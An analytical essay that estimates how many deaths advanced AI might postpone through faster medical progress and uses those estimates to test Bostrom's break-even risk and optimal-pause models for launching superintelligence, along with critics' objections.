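Death rates would keep falling even without powerful AI, so an estimate has to forecast that decline. The forecast should use death rates at given ages, since the number of deaths can rise even as those rates fall if the population is getting older. In the 2010s, life expectancy in Western Europe rose by an average of 65 days a year for men and 40 for women. By the eight-year rule, those gains correspond to death rates falling by about 1.5% and 0.9% a year. A reasonable baseline is therefore a decline of 1% a year,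 with a range of 0.5% to 2%.

Individual diseases can differ. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. Shimabukuro (2026) cites American Cancer Society figures that put the US rate 34% below its 1991 peak, which works out to a fall of about 1.3% a year.

Suppose an estimator expects cancer death rates to be 60% lower 20 years after powerful AI arrives. Cancer kills about 11 million people a year, so with the population held constant, that means 6.6 million fewer deaths in year 20. If rates would fall by 2% a year without AI, they would be 33% lower by then anyway, which accounts for 3.7 million of the 6.6 million. AI's contribution is the other 2.9 million, so crediting it with all 6.6 million would give a figure more than twice as high as it should be. If rates would fall by only 1.3% a year without AI, its contribution would be 4.1 million.

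The error can be much larger when the improvement is modest. *The economic benefits of reducing cardiovascular disease mortality in Quebec, Canada* projects that life expectancy at 65 will rise by 3.4 years between 2012 and 2050 without any special effort. Cutting deaths from heart and artery disease by a quarter would add only 0.3 years to that. Crediting the whole rise between 2012 and 2050 to a programme that achieved this cut would make the programme look 12 times as effective as it was.

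UN forecasts of annual deaths already include a continued fall in death rates, so an estimate that uses them should count only the deaths that AI would postpone beyond that decline. In the cancer example, 7.3 million people would still die of cancer in year 20 without AI, and AI would postpone 2.9 million of those deaths, so the estimate should use a share of 40%.

### Errors that reveal a weak estimate

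Some estimates count the same death under two diseases. If someone with diabetes and heart failure dies, a diabetes charity and a heart charity may both include the death, so adding their totals counts it twice. Deaths by cause should never add up to more than 62 million. In contrast, adding up the gains in life expectancy from curing each disease alone underestimates the gain from curing them all.

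Other estimates count a short extension of life as a life saved. If ivonescimab gave each of 14,000 lung cancer patients an extra 2.8 months, they would gain about 3,300 years together. A complete cure for cancer would add about 13 years for each person who would otherwise have died of it, so the drug would add as many years as curing about 250 people. Reporting 14,000 lives saved would overstate the benefit more than fiftyfold.

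A third kind of estimate applies the causes of death in rich countries to the whole world. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* covers Liangshan, a poor part of China, where eliminating cancer would add only 1.8 years to life expectancy and eliminating respiratory disease 2.7. The differences can be far larger elsewhere. According to *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa*, ending deaths from HIV and tuberculosis in one district would have added 10 years to the lives of 15-year-old boys and 14.7 to those of girls in 2004–2007. By 2017–2018 the gain was about 3 years for both, so even local figures can go out of date quickly.

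### Treatable share and years gained to enter

Each percentage below is a judgment about what share of the deaths still expected without AI could be postponed by AI's additional treatments if everyone who needed them got them. The percentages suit estimates covering about twenty years. Over longer periods they should fall, because ordinary medicine would catch up with some of AI's discoveries.

| Cause | Share of world deaths | Low | Middle | High |
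|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart diseases | 32% | 15% | 40% | 85% |
| Cancers | 18% | 15% | 40% | 85% |
| Infections | 14% | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| Neonatal and maternal conditions | 4% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Accidents | 4% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Everything else, including dementia | 28% | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| **All deaths (treatable share)** | 100% | **10%** | **30%** | **75%** |
| **Years gained per postponed death** | | **2** | **8** | **30** |

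The shares for infections and births are lower because existing medicine could already prevent many of those deaths, and better delivery of that medicine belongs in a separate part of the estimate. The high column is close to Amodei's forecast for cancer, a reduction of 95% or more, once the baseline is subtracted.

The estimates of years gained per postponed death start from the 13 years that a complete cure would add. The government estimated that eliminating cancer would add about 3 years to the average American life. Only about 23% of Americans were dying of cancer at the time, so the gain for each of them would be 3 divided by 0.23, or about 13 years. The same calculation for heart disease, with an average gain of about 4 years and 30% of deaths, also gives about 13. The low estimate of 2 years assumes that most new drugs delay death without curing the disease, as most cancer drugs do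 now. The middle estimate assumes that half of the postponed deaths come from cures that add 13 years and half from drugs that add 3.

The high value is the sum of 13 years from a cure and 17 years from halving the speed of ageing at 50. A reader who accepts the high treatable share but doubts that medicine can slow ageing can enter 13 instead, which cuts the life-years gained by more than half.

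## Working the estimate and using it in arguments about risk

The next table combines the low, middle and high values for every input in the lives-saved formula. It covers the first 20 years after powerful AI arrives, assuming a constant 62 million deaths a year. Each column takes all its values from the same case, so the high column also assumes sweeping regulatory reform.

### Three 20-year estimates

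| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | 4 years | 2 | 1 |
| Clinical trials | 7 years | 5 | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review | 1 year | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Delay, to the nearest year | 12 years | 8 | 4 |
| Build-up | 25 years | 15 | 7 |
| Treatable share | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Coverage | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Deaths postponed a year at full effect | 1.2 million | 9.3 million | 37 million |
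| Deaths postponed in the first 10 years | 0 | 1.9 million | 112 million |
| Deaths postponed in the first 20 years | 1.8 million | 48 million | 484 million |
| Years gained per postponed death | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| Life-years gained | 3.6 million | 390 million | 14.5 billion |

In the middle column, the treatments at full effect postpone 62 million × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9.3 million deaths a year. They postpone none in the first eight years. In year 9 they reach 1/15 of the full effect, in year 10 they reach 2/15, and so on up to 12/15 in year 20. Those fractions add up to 5.2, so the treatments postpone 5.2 × 9.3 million, or about 48 million, deaths over the 20 years.

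If every death were preventable from the first day, the total over the same period would be 1,240 million deaths, which is 26 times the middle estimate and 2.6 times the high one. Almost all of the middle estimate falls in the second decade. In the first decade, the new treatments postpone about as many deaths as now occur in 11 days.

The estimate has no separate line for success rates or trial capacity because they affect the result through the treatable share, but they provide a check on that share. Phase 3 trials are the main bottleneck in all three cases. If AI supplies enough candidates to fill them, companies would launch about 92 new drugs a year in the low case, 240 in the middle case and 1,000 in the high case, compared with 80 today. The low case adds only about 100 drugs between years 12 and 20, many of them for diseases that rarely kill, so a treatable share of 10% may be too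 high even for that case.

The low and high estimates use an extreme value for every input, so they are less likely than any one of those values alone. Some of the high values would probably occur together, since an AI that could predict human biology would also speed up laboratory work. Coverage could stay low even then, because it depends heavily on governments, hospitals and payers. If coverage were 20% and every other value were high, the total would be 121 million instead of 484 million.

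### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their middle values, gives these 20-year totals:

| Input | Total with low value | Total with high value | High total ÷ low total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable share (10% or 75%) | 16 million | 121 million | 7.5 |
| Coverage (20% or 80%) | 19 million | 77 million | 4.0 |
| Delay (12 or 4 years) | 22 million | 84 million | 3.8 |
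| Build-up (25 or 7 years) | 29 million | 84 million | 2.9 |
| Annual deaths (60 or 63 million) | 47 million | 49 million | 1.05 |

The treatable share matters most to the number of lives saved. Coverage and delay are nearly tied, and a slight change to their ranges could reverse their order. When the result is measured in life-years, the years gained per postponed death matter more than any of these, because moving from 2 to 30 years multiplies the result by 15. The two most influential inputs, the treatable share and the years gained per postponed death, also depend most on judgment about future biology.

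Making discovery much faster has a modest effect. If it became ten times faster instead of 2.5 times, the delay would fall from 8 years to 6.5 and the total would rise from 48 million to 61 million. Raising coverage from 50% to 63% would increase the total by the same amount. Regulatory reform matters more in the high case. Without it, very capable AI would face a delay of about 7 years and postpone 372 million deaths, 112 million fewer than with reform.

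The ranking also depends on the period. Over ten years, a 12-year delay reduces the total to zero. Over fifty years, cutting the delay from 12 years to 4 raises the total by only about a quarter.

### What a one-year pause costs

A one-year pause eventually loses one year of benefit at full effect, which is 1.2 million postponed deaths in the low case, 9.3 million in the middle case and 37 million in the high case. For comparison, the mathematician Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

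By that measure, a one-year pause saves as many lives in expectation as it loses in the middle case if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. The high case requires a reduction of about 0.5 points. Even wrongly attributing all 62 million deaths in a year to the pause would raise the required reduction to only 0.8 points.

Counting lives understates the case for a pause, because extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person, while postponing a death in the middle case adds 8. Counted in life-years, the required reduction in risk falls to about 0.02 percentage points in the middle case and 0.35 in the high case. Nobody can measure whether a particular pause would lower the risk by even 0.02 points, or at all. If it had no effect on the risk, the same number of people would still die because of the delay, and the pause would not save anyone.

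### Break-even risk with 1,400 years to gain

Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion because he assumes a far larger gain. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so lives another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

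(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The two sides are equal when *x* is 1 − 40/1,400, so the break-even risk is 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A gain of 5 years gives 11%.

Bostrom also allows for life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good, the break-even risk rises only from 97% to 99% in the 1,400-year case, but from 33% to 67% in the 20-year case. So the smaller the medical gain, the more the argument depends on claims about wealth and happiness, which an estimate of lives saved can't support.

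### Cures that arrive after the launch

In this model, mortality drops on the day of the launch. But Bostrom himself expects AI just short of full artificial general intelligence (AGI) to reduce death rates slowly, because treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach the world's population. A superintelligence might shorten those steps greatly, but in the model it skips them altogether.

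Adding a delay is straightforward. Suppose people face today's death rate for *L* years after the launch, and any catastrophe happens at the start. With a constant risk of dying of 1 in 40 a year, the share of people still alive when the cures arrive is

*s* = e^(−*L*/40)

Only they receive the extra years. If *G* is the number of extra years a survivor gains,

break-even risk = *sG* / (40 + *sG*)

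After 10 years, *s* is 0.78. With *G* = 1,360, the average gain falls to about 1,059 years, and 1,059 / 1,099 is still 96%.

The answer changes much more if people value future years less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for 5% as much as a year now. A remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. With no delay, the break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. A delay lowers the break-even risk further, because the cures arrive in years that count for less and fewer people survive to receive them.

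| Life expectancy after success | Discount rate | No delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% | 31% | 21% |
| 60 years | None | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| 60 years | 3% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| 45 years | None | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| 45 years | 3% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Pointing out that medicine takes time is therefore not enough to rebut the 97% figure. A 20-year wait is trivial next to 1,400 years of life, but it matters when the gain is modest or when people give less weight to distant years.

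Someone who rejects discounting should use the undiscounted rows. Many people think a year of life is worth the same whenever it occurs, and the model accounts separately for the chance of dying before reaching it. But those rows put almost all the weight on the least certain part of the forecast, the centuries after the cures arrive.

The break-even risk also depends on the assumption that the catastrophe would happen at launch. If it could only happen decades later, people would lose fewer years and the break-even risk would be higher. Charles Jones's weak-link argument gives some reason to expect the danger to come first.

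### The three estimates as break-even risks

The low, middle and high estimates use the same formula. For someone who dies after the treatments have reached full effect, the average gain is the treatable share times coverage times the years gained per postponed death. In the middle case that is 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.2 years.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain at full effect | 15 days | 1.2 years | 18 years |
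| Break-even risk if everyone alive receives it | 0.1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| Share of the gain people receive if 1 in 40 dies each year | 55% | 68% | 83% |
| Break-even risk with those early deaths | 0.06% | 2.0% | 27% |

The true value for each column probably lies between its two break-even risks, because fewer than 1 in 40 people die each year. These figures are also somewhat too high, because they hold the treatable share constant for decades when it should fall.

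The high estimate, 27%, is close to the 33% in Bostrom's 20-year case. About half of it depends on slowing ageing. If each postponed death adds 13 years of life instead of 30, the estimate falls to 14%. None of the three estimates is near 97%, because reaching that figure would require medicine to stop ageing altogether and to reach everyone.

Some published estimates of the danger exceed the middle break-even risk. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10% for the next ten years. A 10% risk would be acceptable on the high estimate but far too large on the middle one. A 50% risk would be too large on both, but acceptable by a wide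 margin if success brought 1,400 undiscounted years. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the launch because they expect different gains from medicine.

### Launching now, later or never

Break-even risk compares a launch now with no launch ever. The practical choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when AI may be safer, and a risk below break-even can still be worth reducing first. Bostrom models this choice too. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, the best time to wait is

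*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − 1/*V*) ]

Here *m* is today's death rate, 1/40, and *V* is life expectancy after a successful launch. People gain by waiting as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away during that year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

The first three rows below are Bostrom's results for safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year. The last two apply his formula to a smaller gain, without discounting.

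| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after success | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 60 years | No wait | 10.8 years | 19.5 years | 24.0 years |
| 60 years, with cures 10 years after launch | No wait | 12.5 years | 21.2 years | 25.6 years |

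At an initial risk of 20%, reducing the assumed 1,400 years to 60 lengthens the wait from 8 months to almost 11 years. Optimism about medicine therefore affects how long to wait even when, by the break-even test, launching is better than never launching.

Safety work might not progress at a steady 10% a year. Bostrom expects it to go fastest after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems. His more detailed models usually recommend what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that pre-deployment stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

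The constant death rate is a larger problem, because a rate of 1 in 40 implies about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual 62 million. Bostrom chose it to produce the right average lifespan, but most people alive are young and will die decades from now, so the model overstates how many die during a short wait. With the actual rate of just under 0.8% a year, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years at an initial risk of 20%, even with 1,400 years to gain. The true figure would be slightly lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The same error makes the earlier break-even table somewhat overstate the harm of delay.

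A pause might also never end. In the post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026), wolajacy argues that stopping now would scare off investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. The post reverses a well-known warning about superintelligence to read "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom also lists permanent abandonment among the dangers of a pause, along with work moving to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

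How much this matters again depends on the gain. Suppose the risk is 10% today, a pause has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and we ignore deaths during the pause itself. If success brings 1,400 years, the pause would have to cut the risk to 0.3% to be worthwhile. If success brings 60 years, cutting it to 7.4% is enough. On the middle estimate, where the break-even risk is 2–3%, even a permanent halt would be better than launching at a 10% risk.

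### Objections and replies

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In a reply to readers, he said he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate how life expectancy can rise even when risk is high, and he advised them not to focus on the exact numbers.

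Much of the criticism is that he leaves out future generations. If everyone dies, nobody will be born later, and many people alive today care about that. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. A small concern for the future can thus delay the launch by years, because the model's benefits are so large that people can give up a tenth of them and still gain a great deal.

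Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the interests of existing people as the only correct standard, but that they could be one part of a more complex view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, which is true of most budgets. But someone can care less about future people and still think extinction would be much worse than eight billion separate deaths, and the model excludes that view.

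*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends a narrower focus in another way. It argues that if AI replaced humanity, this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive but not for the long-term future of intelligence, because AI systems could still spread through the universe. Readers will accept this argument only if they value a future without humans, and it doesn't reduce the loss to the eight billion.

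The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but Bostrom can't rebut it with a model based on life expectancy. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents.

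Haggstrom also thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but a surgical patient can refuse. When another critic raised this point, Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform the decision regardless of who should make it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give an AI company the right to act on the result.

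Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that the paper only explores one set of assumptions. Another reader predicted that people would quote the paper this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Anyone who cites the 97% should therefore also cite its assumptions.

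Bostrom notes that the risk can also mean the expected share of people who die at launch. A commenter objected that, under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching at a risk below 97% raises average life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology advance, and that many people care about how unequal the outcome is. His reply is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that life expectancy alone can't determine what risk is acceptable.

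Other readers asked who would get the treatment. If 3,000 billionaires lived 1,400 years and everyone else got nothing, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. Less extreme inequality weakens the argument much less. With 20% coverage, the low value used above, the undiscounted break-even risk falls from 97% to 87% if success brings 1,400 years, and from 33% to 9% if it brings 60 years. Bostrom treats access as outside the paper's scope. His model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which several commenters feared.

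Superintelligence may not be the only way to get the cures. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even if no superintelligence is launched. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then make sense, since most people would live to see it. A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. He replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

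His reply changes what an estimate of AI's medical benefits implies about whether to hurry. If AI systems that people can already control would postpone most of the 48 million deaths in the middle estimate, those deaths are a reason to use such systems in medicine rather than to launch something more dangerous. People would also live longer, so fewer would die while waiting for the more dangerous system.

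### Accepting a later cure for a safer transition

In Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, podcast host Tristan Harris calls a cancer cure one of the most common arguments for racing to superintelligence. Some people with the most to gain from a cure reject that argument. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley and a former mentee of Amodei, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She told Transformer "I will wait a little longer for a cure" if that lets society approach the new technology more carefully, and she would accept losing her fertility as a consequence of waiting.

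Pierson's view fits the arithmetic of a short pause, which has to reduce the risk only slightly to save as many life-years as it loses. But she speaks only for herself, and someone who already has advanced cancer might choose differently. Bostrom argues that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait and less to lose.

His argument is weaker for the people closest to death because cures take time to arrive. The next table compares an average person with someone whose life expectancy is two years, assuming that treatment gives either 20 extra years and that nobody discounts the future.

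| Break-even risk | 40 years left | 2 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Cures arrive at launch | 33% | 91% |
| Cures arrive 8 years after launch | 29% | 15% |

If treatment is available on the day of the launch, the ill person should accept almost any risk. If it arrives 8 years later, as in the middle estimate, that person has less than a 2% chance of living long enough to be treated, and should accept only about half as much risk as the average person. A launch today would most help people who will fall ill a decade or more from now, and many of them could also benefit from a somewhat later launch.
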